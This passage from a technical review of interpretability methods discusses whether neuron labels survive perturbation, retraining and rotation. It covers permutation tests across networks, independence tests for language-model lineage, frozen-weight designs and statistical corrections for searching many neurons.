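| Strongest noise tested | VGG-16 | 10.0% | 56.6% | 93.5% |
| Strongest noise tested | ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 92.7% | 12.9% |
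| Rounding to 4 bits | ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Rounding to 2 bits | ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 99.9% | 31.5% |
| Pruning 99% of the layer | ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 32.6% | 81.1% |
| Pruning 91% of the layer | YOLO-v5n | 48.7% | 50.0% | 65.9% |

In most cases the network no longer worked well by the time its neurons became unrecognisable, but there were exceptions. Under the strongest noise, the method recovered only 12.9% of the neurons in DeepLab-v3, which divides street scenes into regions, although the model's error rose only from 32.3% to 39.7%. Under pruning, the method lost track of some neurons in the ResNets and YOLO-v5n when the networks' error had risen only a little. De Sousa Trias and colleagues attribute the pruning results to connections that bypass the pruned layer, which let these networks keep working after much of the layer is removed.

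Simpler methods did worse. Ranking neurons by the norm of their weights gives an order that doesn't depend on their index, but in a VGG-16 layer the smallest gap between two neurons' norms was around $10^{-5}$. Rounding the weights scrambled this ranking before it reduced the network's accuracy. The team also tried to identify neurons by their responses to a single input, chosen to make every neuron respond differently. After 1% more training, this method put only 10% of them in the correct position.

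Labels based on activations can be misleading. The team found two neurons in the VGG-16 layer whose outputs had a cosine similarity of 1 on the images they tried, while the cosine similarity between their weights was −0.02. The neurons computed different things, but the activation function hid the difference on those images. A researcher who looked only at those activations would have given both neurons the same label.

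Cosine similarity also misses some changes because it ignores length. If a neuron's weights are multiplied by a positive constant and nothing else changes, the cosine stays at 1 but the network behaves differently. In the paper's example, a vision system stopped detecting pedestrians. The team's remedy is to compare the norms as well. In a ReLU network, that would also flag harmless rescaling, where the output weights make up for the change.

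These tests work because the altered network is built from the original's weights. A network trained from a new seed learns its own weights, so we need a different test to find out whether its neuron 945 is related to neuron 945 in the original.

### Shuffling the pairing between two networks

Suppose networks A and B have the same architecture and we want to compare a layer of $m$ units. We run both networks on the same inputs and compute $S_{ij}$, the correlation between the activations of unit $i$ in A and unit $j$ in B. The statistic is the average correlation over pairs with the same index:

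$$T_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} S_{ii}$$

We then shuffle the pairing. If a permutation $\pi$ pairs unit $i$ in A with unit $\pi(i)$ in B, the average becomes

$$T(\pi) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} S_{i\,\pi(i)}$$

In a small layer we can try all $m!$ pairings. The p-value is the fraction of them that score at least as high as the same-index pairing. In a larger layer we draw $N$ random permutations $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N$ and use

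$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{t : T(\pi_t) \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{N+1}$$

The added 1s count the actual pairing as one of the possibilities. The p-value is valid because the units of an independently trained network are exchangeable, so the same-index pairing is no more likely to score well than any other. This holds even if the networks share training data.

Here is an example with invented correlations for a layer of four units.

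| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| **A2** | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **A3** | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| **A4** | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The same-index pairs are on the diagonal, and their average correlation is 0.10. Across all 24 possible pairings, the mean of this average correlation is 0.28, and 19 pairings, including the actual one, have a value of at least 0.10. The p-value is 19/24, or about 0.79, so there is no sign that units with the same index behave similarly.

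Yet every unit in A has a close counterpart in B. Pairing A1 with B2, A2 with B4, A3 with B1 and A4 with B3 gives an average correlation of 0.825. If B's units had been in the order B2, B4, B1, B3, these four correlations would have been on the diagonal. None of the other 23 pairings has as high an average, so the p-value would have been 1/24, or about 0.042. That is the smallest p-value possible with four units, however similar the networks are. Three units have six pairings, so their p-value cannot fall below 1/6. In a large layer the limit depends on the number of random draws, and 999 draws allow a p-value as low as 0.001.

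When a same-index pairing does no better than chance, we have no reason to carry a label from neuron 945 in one network to neuron 945 in the other. Each label could still describe its own neuron accurately, because the calculation doesn't use the labels. The second network could also still contain the first one's roles, as the example shows. A very low p-value wouldn't confirm any label either. It would mean only that the two networks' units line up by index, and in a large layer even a slight similarity can produce a very low p-value.

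Methods for comparing weights or activations across networks already account for the arbitrary order of hidden units. The method in *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) treats each hidden layer as an unordered set of units. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) reorders the units of networks trained from different seeds so that similar units share an index before comparing the networks' weights.

### Testing whether two language models share an origin

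Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use the same reasoning to test whether two models have a common ancestor. If the models started from separate random weights, units with the same index should be no more alike than chance allows, so a much closer match means the models are related. Models count as independent here if their initial weights were independent, even if one of them learned by imitating the other's outputs.

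The team tested 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture, which make 210 pairs, 69 of them related. One of its tests compares the distance between two models' weights with the distances after 99 random reorderings of the hidden units and the residual stream's coordinates. The smallest possible p-value was therefore 0.01. Pairing Llama 2 with each of four models derived from it gave that value, while pairing it with four unrelated models gave values between 0.26 and 0.98.

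Earlier researchers had concluded that the distance between weights was unreliable, because some related models are further apart than some unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the reorderings solve this by giving each pair its own baseline. Comparing the models' outputs worked less well. By that measure, two unrelated models were closer to Llama 2 than CodeLlama was, even though CodeLlama is derived from Llama 2.

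A faster test first finds the best one-to-one matching between the units of two models, using the cosine similarity of their weights or activations. It then computes the rank correlation between each unit's index and its partner's index. For unrelated models, the correlation should be close to zero. In the four-unit example, the partners of units 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 2, 4, 1 and 3, which gives a rank correlation of 0. For related models, most units have a partner at the same index, so the correlation is high.

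This test identified all 69 related pairs when its results were combined over all 32 layers. The p-values for Llama 2 and its descendants were below about $10^{-307}$, too small for the computer to represent. This included even Llemma, whose developers had trained it on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2.

The most direct evidence about retraining comes from a check for false alarms. The team trained two models with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo architecture on the same dataset, with different initial weights and a different data order, and compared them at four points between 100 million and 18 billion tokens. Matching units by their weights gave p-values from 0.64 to 0.82, and matching them by their activations gave 0.12 to 0.48. So the models' indices didn't line up, even though the architecture and dataset were the same. This is only one pair of models,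 and 18 billion tokens is less than 1% of Llama 2's training data. But the result is consistent with the symmetry argument, which holds for any length of training.

The test relies on assumptions about training. Dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, breaks the symmetry if one treats the choice of units as fixed. The authors extend their proof to dropout by treating that choice as random, and add that developers of language models seldom use dropout now.

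A more practical weakness is that anyone can fool the test by copying a model, fine-tuning it and then shuffling its hidden units so that the indices no longer line up. A failed index test therefore doesn't prove that two models are independent. The team made a second test, for gated neurons, to address this. It matches the units twice, once by their gate readings and once by their other input readings, and checks whether both matchings pair the same units. Shuffling moves a unit's two readings together, so it can't hide the relationship between the models.

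For the 141 unrelated pairs, the p-values from this second test were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be when there is no relationship to detect. This is also limited evidence that roles do not recur widely across unrelated models. If a large share of units had close counterparts in unrelated models, both matchings would tend to find them, and the p-values would cluster near 0. The test could easily miss a small share.

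The second test also revealed a case in which units did recur at new positions. The team replaced the MLP blocks of Vicuna, a descendant of Llama 2, one at a time. Each new block started with random weights and twice as many units, and was trained to reproduce the old block's outputs. The test still linked every retrained block to the original Llama 2, with values below $10^{-307}$, so the two matchings agreed far more than expected by chance. This retraining was much narrower than training a whole model again, since the rest of the network stayed fixed and each new block was copying the old one.

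Matching can also track neurons when a developer shrinks a model. Meta created Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, which cut the first MLP block from 14,336 units to 8,192. The surviving units appear to come from all over the original block, not just its first 8,192 positions. Looking up the smaller model's neurons by index in a catalogue of the larger model's neurons would give the wrong entries, but the matching suggests which entry belongs to each neuron.

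### Networks designed to keep roles in place

A designer can give indices a meaning by making the units different from one another before training starts. Bürgin and colleagues study when this works. They call neurons identifiable if the same features end up at the same neurons in independent training runs. The networks they examine replace an ordinary weight matrix with

$$W_{\text{eff}} = F + D \odot W$$

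Here $W$ holds the trainable weights, and $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. $F$ and $D$ are fixed and identical in every run. In the main design, $D$ consists of ones and zeros, and each zero keeps one weight from being trained. $F$ sets these frozen weights to random values of typical size $\sigma_F$. In handwritten-digit classifiers with 512 units per hidden layer, for example, each hidden unit had 64 frozen input weights.

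Suppose the layer needs a unit that detects some feature. Every unit may be able to learn it, but a unit whose frozen weights already point in roughly the right direction can do so with smaller trainable weights. The paper calls the smallest weight norm with which a unit can compute a function its realisation cost. Training tends to favour small weights, so the feature should usually end up at a unit where this norm is small, and that will be the same unit in every run.

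When the frozen weights are large compared with the trained ones, swapping the roles of units $i$ and $j$ raises the total squared cost by about

$$\frac{2}{\mu_D}\,\lVert v_i - v_j \rVert^2$$

where $v_i$ is the part of unit $i$'s frozen weights that lies in directions along which the layer's inputs actually vary, and $\mu_D$ is the average squared entry of $D$. Two units are easy to tell apart if these vectors are far from each other. If they are close, the units can trade roles from one run to the next at almost no cost.

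To test this, the team trained pairs of networks and scored three ways of pairing their units: by index, by the best matching, and at random. The score was the total correlation between paired units, or $T$ from the previous test times the number of units. With large enough frozen weights, pairing by index scored almost as high as the best matching, and random pairings scored much lower. This was true for digit classifiers and for networks trained on small photographs, and at every stage of training. The three scores are more informative than a p-value alone because they also show how much of the possible similarity pairing by index captures.

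When the frozen weights were set to zero instead, each unit was still missing a different set of inputs, so the units were no longer formally interchangeable. But the networks behaved much like ordinary ones, because real inputs are highly redundant. A missing pixel's brightness can often be estimated from the neighbouring pixels, so a unit without that input can still learn nearly the same functions as any other unit, about as easily.

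The team confirmed this with artificial data made from two numbers. When it copied each number to many input positions, freezing weights at zero did little to fix the units' roles. When each number appeared in only one position, freezing weights at zero was enough to fix them, because a unit cut off from that position had no other way to receive the number.

Another way to measure identifiability is to average the weights of two trained networks, entry by entry. If units with the same index have the same role, the averaged network should work about as well as the originals. Otherwise, averaging mixes unrelated weights and accuracy falls. Ordinary digit classifiers and those with weights frozen at zero did badly on this test, while those with large frozen weights did well. All the designs did reasonably well when one network's units were reordered to match the other's before averaging. So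 the ordinary networks had learned largely compatible units, but in different positions.

Success also depends on how many independent directions the data vary in, so large frozen weights alone don't guarantee it. The team trained networks with 64 units per layer on artificial data with 2, 8 or 32 such directions. The theory predicts that the smallest distance between any two of the vectors $v_i$ is proportional to $\sigma_F\sqrt{k}\,m^{-2/k}$, where $k$ is the number of directions and $m$ the number of units. Among 64 random points in two dimensions, some are bound to nearly coincide, but in 32 dimensions even the closest pair is likely to be well separated.

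| Directions in the data ($k$) | $\sqrt{k}\,m^{-2/k}$ for $m = 64$ | Accuracy lost at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 46.4 points |
| 8 | 1.0 | 15.7 points |
| 32 | 4.4 | 6.1 points |

The last column compares the averaged network's training accuracy with the mean accuracy of the two networks it was made from. Each figure comes from only two pairs of networks, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the differences are large and in the direction the theory predicts.

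Bürgin and colleagues argue that frozen weights keep roles stable by making some functions easy for a unit to implement and others hard, which limits what the unit can learn with weights of a reasonable size. They prove a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks. If the trained part of the weights stays small relative to the frozen part, the network remains close to one with random hidden units, and such a network can't approximate some functions well.

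They also tried the method on a vision transformer, which classifies images. With $\sigma_F = 1$, averaging two of these models worked noticeably better than averaging two ordinary ones, but accuracy was still well below that of the individual trained models. Raising $\sigma_F$ to 2 made the transformer harder to train.

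## Tests that rotate a hidden layer

Rotating a hidden layer tests whether its neurons are easier to label than arbitrary mixtures of them. If the neurons are no easier to label, the labels reflect something about the layer as a whole, and a catalogue of its neurons is only one of infinitely many possible catalogues.

Let $a$ be the vector of a layer's activations and $g$ the rest of the network, so that the output is $g(a)$. The researcher draws a random orthogonal matrix $Q$ and computes

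$$r = Qa, \qquad r_i = \sum_j Q_{ij}\,a_j$$

Multiplying by $Q^{\top}$ before the next layer undoes the rotation, so $g(Q^{\top}r) = g(a)$ and the network's output doesn't change. The researcher then labels each $r_i with the same method used for the neurons and compares the results. In a layer of 256 units, a typical entry of $Q$ is about 1/16 in size, so each new axis depends a little on every unit.

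### Why rotation is not a symmetry of the layer

The researcher has to undo the rotation explicitly because, unlike a reordering, a rotation generally gives a different result when applied before the nonlinear function $\sigma$ than after it: $\sigma(Qz) \neq Q\,\sigma(z)$.

Rotating the inputs to two ReLU units by 45 degrees turns $(z_1, z_2)$ into $(z_1 - z_2,\ z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Suppose one image gives the units the inputs $(1, 2)$ and another gives them $(0.5, 2.5)$. Without the rotation, ReLU leaves both pairs unchanged, so later layers can distinguish the images. With it, the inputs become $(-0.71, 2.12)$ and $(-1.41, 2.12)$, and ReLU turns both into $(0, 2.12)$, so no later layer can recover the difference.

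Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, identified which invertible linear changes can pass through a nonlinearity $\sigma$. An invertible matrix $A$ qualifies if there is a matrix $B$ such that $\sigma(Az) = B\,\sigma(z)$ for all $z$. Every invertible matrix qualifies when there is no nonlinearity, but with ReLU only reorderings combined with positive rescalings do. *Relative Representations* (2024) notes that for GELU, too, every such matrix is a reordering combined with a scaling of individual axes.

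The nonlinearity therefore makes the neurons' axes different from other directions. Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) defines it as a basis that encourages features to align with its axes, and adds that they often don't. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports a direct test of the nonlinearity's role, in which new activation functions gave networks a different privileged basis. After training, the activations clustered only around the new directions.

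Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether a network can learn to work around a rotation. They took an image classifier with 92% accuracy, rotated the first layer's values before the nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained all the later ones. They then did the same to the second layer, and so on. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and the error rose about as much as when they left the same layers at random, untrained weights. Godfrey and colleagues ran a similar test on one layer at a time and found that a random reordering with positive rescaling did much less damage than a random rotation.

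### Are random directions as easy to label as neurons?

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues compared single units with random directions in a digit classifier and in AlexNet, which classifies photographs. For single units, they collected the images that produced the highest activation. For random directions $v$, they collected the images $x$ with the highest $\langle \phi(x), v\rangle$, where $\phi(x)$ is the layer's activation vector. The top images had something in common for both units and random directions. For example, one random direction in the digit classifier picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. The team concluded that meaning seemed to lie in the whole space of activations rather than in individual units.

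*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) reached a different conclusion with a stricter measure. The team assembled images labelled for 1,197 concepts, such as colours, textures and objects, most of them marked pixel by pixel. AlexNet is a convolutional network, so each unit produces a grid of activations, one for each region of the image. For each unit, the team set a threshold that only the top 0.5% of its activations exceeded, and compared the regions above it with the regions where each concept was present. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the intersection over union of these regions was above 0.04. This cutoff is low, but the paper reports that the networks ranked in the same order at other cutoffs.

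The team applied this to the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, in a version trained to recognise places. After a random rotation, the layer had 80% fewer distinct concepts with a detector. Partial rotations, which moved the axes only some of the way, caused smaller drops. (The number of distinct concepts can fall because fewer axes match any concept or because more axes match the same few, and the 80% figure doesn't separate the two.)

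In an extended version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets and found a drop in both networks. To check that the rotated layer was just as useful to the network, they froze the lower layers of an AlexNet and retrained the top layers from scratch, which gave 51.9% accuracy without a rotation and 51.7% with one. This result doesn't conflict with what Brown and colleagues found, because here the rotation came after the nonlinearity, where the next layer's weights can absorb it.

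The 2013 and 2017 results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Szegedy and colleagues judged by eye whether the few images that activated a direction most strongly were alike, and noted that their analysis did not explain what happens on other inputs. Bau and colleagues scored a direction on the whole dataset, so its score fell if it fired where the concept was absent or failed to fire where it was present. A direction can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. For example, Zhou and colleagues show a rotated axis whose top images consistently contain heads, but whose score for "head" over all the images is lower than that of the best single unit.

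*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), a study of the language model BERT, shows how little the top examples can reveal. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a coordinate of BERT's final layer, the top sentences for a random direction, or random sentences. The annotators did not know whether a set was random.

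| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Average number of sentences fitting the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate | 25 | 80% | 6.80 |
| A random direction | 33 | 82% | 6.89 |
| Random choice | 29 | 14% | 5.05 |

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction would then tend to be neighbours and have something in common, whether or not the model uses that direction. The same could well be true of the images in the 2013 study. But the BERT coordinates belong to the residual stream, not to the hidden layer of an MLP block, so there was less reason to expect them to beat random directions.

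Godfrey and colleagues found further evidence that the nonlinearity matters. They repeated the Network Dissection test on two image networks, one of them a modified ResNet-50, that had no activation function at the point of measurement. In both, rotation did not reduce the fraction of interpretable units. So Network Dissection gives good evidence that single units are more interpretable than rotated ones in layers with a suitable nonlinearity, but this result doesn't extend to every vector inside a network.

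### Directions chosen for a purpose

A random rotation is a weak competitor. Neurons could easily beat it and still be worse than a carefully chosen set of directions.

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, measured both comparisons in 12 language models. They studied the residual stream, where a rotation can be an exact symmetry of the network's function. For each of several linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is, they found the coordinate that correlated with it best and measured the correlation again on new examples. They did this for the original coordinates, for random rotations, and for a rotation that they optimised to make the correlations as high as possible.

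The original coordinates beat random rotations by 0.018 to 0.054 on average, depending on the type of property, but the optimised rotation did much better than either. It beat the original coordinates in all 12 models for every type of property. A single rotation fitted to all 16 tasks at once did about as well as a separate rotation for each property.

Because the function doesn't favour any coordinates of the stream, the small advantage of the original ones needs another explanation. De Varda and colleagues suggest that it may arise because Adam adjusts each weight separately. A stream coordinate that receives most of its input from a few MLP neurons might also come to respond to the same inputs as those neurons. They did not test either idea.

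*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components. The first principal component of a layer is the direction along which its activations vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the earlier ones. The full set of components is therefore a rotation of the neurons' axes, chosen to fit the data.

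In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, the first 42 components accounted for 80% of the variance in activations. Matching that took the 2,782 neurons with the highest variance. Fewer than 42 neurons could never have matched the components, because no other set of 42 perpendicular directions can capture more variance, but the size of the gap shows that many neurons in the layer vary together. In most layers, removing the top components also reduced accuracy more than removing the top neurons.

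To measure interpretability, Dey and colleagues showed 22 people two rows of images for each neuron or component, one ordered along the axis and one shuffled, and asked them to pick the row with a coherent progression. On average, participants did better with components than with neurons in every layer. Spotting a progression is a different skill from naming a concept. Images could change smoothly from dark textures to bright ones along an axis that doesn't detect any particular thing, and a good detector for dogs might show no clear progression below its highest activations. The result therefore doesn't contradict Network Dissection, which also used AlexNet but compared its units with random directions.

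Principal components depend on the scale of each neuron, a weakness that the neurons' own axes don't have. Suppose two ReLU neurons each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The first component weights them equally and captures 90% of their variance. If we rescale the first neuron by a factor of 10, as with unit 1 in the earlier three-unit network, the first component moves to within 5 degrees of that neuron's axis. A label for "component 1" could therefore change even though the network's behaviour stayed the same. Dividing each neuron's activation by its standard deviation before computing the components would remove this problem.

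### Splitting one neuron into several directions

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) uses rotation for a different purpose. Its method, ROTATE, takes one neuron's weight vector and searches for nearby directions in the residual stream that have a clearer meaning, without mixing neurons with one another.

The search relies on kurtosis, which is high when a few vocabulary tokens have scores far from the rest. Avrahamy and colleagues first checked a set of neurons that earlier researchers had identified as encoding a single concept. The median neuron in this set had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. For a neuron with weight vector $w$, ROTATE then looks for a rotated vector $v$ that minimises

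$$-\lambda \log\bigl(1 + \mathrm{Kurt}(W_U v)\bigr) + 1 - \cos(w, v)$$

The first term rewards high kurtosis, the rest penalises moving away from the original weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Once the search has found a direction, called a vocabulary channel, it masks the tokens that contributed most and starts again. The search ran for 50 rounds on each weight vector. It uses only the weights, although describing a channel in words also requires example texts.

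The team tested 100 neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B-it and two of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A language model wrote some texts that matched a neuron's description and some that did not, and the neuron passed if it fired significantly more on the matching texts. The average score ranged from 0.46 to 0.71 across the layers. The team also tested directions from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as sums of a few learned features. These directions scored between 0.33 and 0.49. The chance level was 0.17 to 0.25.

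The channels also appear to work separately. When the team removed one channel from a neuron's output weights and had the model put the remaining vector into words, that channel's tokens appeared 87–90% less often. Removing a different channel made those tokens slightly more common.

Combining the descriptions of a neuron's channels gave a better label for the whole neuron. In head-to-head comparisons on Llama, a judge model usually chose these labels over ones based on top-activating texts. The advantage was largest for texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, about which the strongest examples provide the least information.

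These results support cataloguing by neuron, with a longer entry for each one. They don't show that a rotated hidden layer would be easier to label, since ROTATE never builds one. Avrahamy and colleagues also report that the method finds the same channels when its search starts from different random points, but they ran those searches on the same weights, without retraining the language models.

### Whether separately trained networks share their axes

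A layer can have a privileged basis even if every training run puts different features on its axes. Brown and colleagues tested whether the features differ between runs by training pairs of ResNet20 image classifiers from different seeds. They found the one-to-one matching of neurons with the highest total covariance and used it to score how similar the two networks were. Two networks that differed only in the order of their neurons would have scored close to 1. The actual scores were far below that and hardly changed as the layers grew up to 32 times wider. Except in the narrowest networks, two trained networks scored lower than two untrained ones.

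A good average of two networks' weights may not be evidence that their neurons agree. Brown and colleagues confirmed that averaging after matching the neurons works better in wider networks, but they found the same for averaging without matching, and even for averaging a trained network with a random one. Wide networks seem to tolerate noise better, which improves the average even if the neurons are no more alike. Bürgin and colleagues' averaging tests are less exposed to this problem because the team compared different designs and also measured the correlations between units directly.

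Brown and colleagues made the neurons of two networks more alike by copying the first two blocks of one network into another, freezing them, and training the rest from new random weights. This clearly raised the matching score in two types of image network. The later layers of both networks followed the same early blocks, much like the networks with identical frozen weights in the study by Bürgin and colleagues.

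Another approach is to join the early layers of one network to the late layers of another. Godfrey and colleagues did this with 32 pairs of image classifiers trained from different seeds. When the joining layer could only reorder and rescale neurons, the combined network lost less than about 10 percentage points of accuracy at most layers. The loss was smaller when the joining layer could mix neurons freely. So some of what the two networks had in common was spread over several neurons, and one-to-one matching would miss it.

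Even so, the axes of separately trained networks are somewhat related. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compares image classifiers with different seeds, architectures and training data while gradually rotating the axes, and reports that the original axes align better than chance. This is compatible with Brown and colleagues' low scores, since two networks can agree more than randomly rotated ones and still be far from identical. Gurnee and colleagues use a rotated layer as a baseline for the same reason when they match GPT-2 neurons across seeds.

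De Varda and colleagues made a similar comparison for the residual streams of language models. They matched each coordinate of one model to its best-correlated coordinate in another and measured the correlation on held-out sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27 across 12 pairs of models with the original coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The drop was small but occurred in every pair. Two copies of Pythia-160M trained from different seeds had the highest correlation, 0.30, but rotation reduced it by about as much as in the other pairs.

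The study also followed pairs of Pythia models through training at five sizes. The original coordinates' advantage in correlation over rotated ones averaged 0.003 before training, which was not statistically significant, and 0.014 at the end. Most of the increase came late, after about 60 billion tokens. Training therefore aligns some coordinates across seeds, but only slightly. Because each coordinate could be matched to any coordinate in the other model, these correlations don't show whether the matched pairs had the same index.

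## Tests that label the same neuron again

Suppose researchers label a neuron "song titles", retrain the network from a new seed, find the neuron's closest counterpart and label it "dates". The two neurons may differ, but the researchers might also have got two different labels by labelling the first neuron twice. To tell these cases apart, they need to measure how often a label changes when the neuron doesn't, by keeping the network fixed and varying only the labelling data. If repeated labels for the same neuron agree half the time, then 50% agreement after retraining is as good a result as the method can give.

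The first label may also have been a coincidence from the start, and there is a simple test for that.

### Shuffling the inputs

Let $a_i$ be a neuron's activation on input $i$, let $c_i$ be 1 if a concept is present in the input and 0 otherwise, and let $r$ be the correlation between the two. The researcher keeps the activations fixed, randomly shuffles the values of $c_i$ across inputs, and recomputes the correlation, repeating this many times. The p-value depends on how many shuffles give a correlation of at least $r$, using the same formula as in the comparison of two networks. Unlike in that comparison, the hidden units stay in place, and the shuffle breaks the link between activations and concept.

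A low p-value indicates that the activations are associated with the concept, but not that training gave the neuron this role. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a test in which simple classifiers predicted from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive. The classifiers beat random guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than classifiers applied to 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The words of a review presumably carry enough information about its tone that some of it gets through even random layers. To rule out an association that would appear without training, researchers also need to run the same analysis on a randomised network.

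### Reporting the best of many neurons

Researchers usually compute the correlation for every neuron in a layer and report the highest, rather than picking one neuron in advance. With so many neurons, the highest correlation can look strong by chance alone.

If a neuron and a concept are unrelated, their correlation over $n$ independent inputs varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. For 1,000 inputs that is 0.032. The largest of 10,000 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.85 on average, so the best of 10,000 unrelated neurons will have a correlation of about

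$$\frac{3.85}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx 0.12$$

A correlation of 0.12 would have a p-value below 0.0001 for a neuron chosen in advance. But if we pick the best of 10,000 neurons, we should expect a correlation that high even if none of them has anything to do with the concept, and about one time in 20 the best would exceed 0.14 by luck.

*Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) gives a general distribution for the largest chance correlation. This distribution depends on how the variables correlate with one another, which matters here because the neurons in a layer are not independent. The effect doesn't seem strong, though. In simulations with 1,000 variables, the distribution changed only modestly when 500 of them had correlations of 0.8 with one another.

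Chance correlations can be larger when neurons and concepts are rarely active. Suppose each neuron is on for 10 of the 1,000 inputs and the concept is also present in 10. If a neuron and the concept coincide on three inputs, their correlation is 0.29. This is very unlikely for one unrelated neuron, but the chance that at least one of 10,000 independent neurons overlaps this much is about 57%. The normal approximation, which gives a typical highest correlation of 0.12, would be badly wrong here.

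Shuffling deals with both problems if the researcher repeats the whole search each time. *PERMUTOOLS* (2024), a software package for permutation tests, calls this max correction. After each shuffle of the concept marks, the researcher computes the correlation for every neuron and keeps only the largest. The researcher then checks whether the best correlation with the real marks exceeds those from the shuffles. All neurons get the same shuffled marks, so the test preserves their correlations with one another and the rarity of their activations.

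The usual alternative is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. With 10,000 neurons, a neuron's p-value must be 0.000005 or lower to be significant at the 5% level, which takes at least 199,999 shuffles. With max correction, 999 shuffles can give a corrected p-value as low as 0.001.

Searching over many concepts adds to the problem. Trying 1,000 concepts on each of 10,000 neurons means running ten million tests, and the correction should cover all of them. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), which looks for interpretable neurons in models of tabular data, therefore counts a neuron and a concept as a match only if the neuron stands out from other neurons for that concept and the concept stands out from other concepts for that neuron. The paper combines the two p-values with a Bonferroni correction.

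### Why whole documents should move together

The calculation above was for 1,000 independent inputs, but the tokens of a text are not independent. Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing keyness using permutation tests*, notes that a word may appear several times in some texts and not at all in others. Activations cluster in the same way, since a neuron that fires on one football term in a match report will probably fire on the next.

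Suppose we have 100 documents of 1,000 tokens each. Within a document, any two tokens have a correlation of 0.1 in the neuron's activation and 0.1 in the concept marks, which is quite weak. If the neuron and the concept are otherwise unrelated, this clustering multiplies the variance of their overall correlation by about

$$1 + 999 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \approx 11$$

In this example, because the tokens are clustered, the correlation between two unrelated neurons has a standard deviation 3.3 times as large as it would have for independent tokens. Shuffling single tokens destroys the clusters, so the shuffled correlations vary too little and the real correlation looks exceptional. About 55% of unrelated neurons would pass a two-sided test at the 5% level.

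The remedy is to shuffle in larger blocks. The researcher cuts the documents to the same length, then gives each one the complete sequence of concept marks from another. This keeps the clusters intact, so the comparison is fair. However, 100,000 tokens provide much less evidence than 100,000 independent observations would.

Neuroscientists have had the same problem with recordings from real brains, where activity drifts slowly. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, and tested whether the rates tracked how rewarding an action was in an unrelated learning task. The standard analysis found that 42% of the neurons did, when slightly under 10% should have passed by chance. When the researchers reanalysed real neurons with a method that allows for drift, they no longer found convincing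 evidence of such neurons. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, which responds to their work, also says that slow fluctuations make such correlations hard to demonstrate.

So a permutation test does make assumptions, although people often describe it as free of them. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) argues that every choice of what to shuffle implies a particular definition of "no relationship". For brain responses to speech and other natural stimuli, the paper recommends misaligning the stimulus and the response, which is similar to moving whole documents.

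### One neuron on several datasets

A correlation can pass all these tests and still hold only for the kind of text the researcher used. The best-known demonstration is the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, whose annotators found patterns in random directions as often as in single coordinates. The same study shows what happens when the dataset changes. (What the study calls neurons are these coordinates.)

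The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most were about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. In Wikipedia passages, the sentences that activated it most began with a date, such as 15 September 1940, and described an event. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have found a clear pattern and had no reason to doubt it.

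Neuron 221 was not unusual. Across four datasets with 624,712 sentences in total, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

Part of the explanation is that each dataset covers only a narrow slice of English. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's dataset from BERT's vectors with high accuracy. The ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38% of comparisons between two datasets. In the other 62%, the strongest sentence from one dataset activated the neuron less than the tenth-strongest from the other.

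Some of the noise came from the annotators. One found 23 patterns in 40 sets of sentences, and another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

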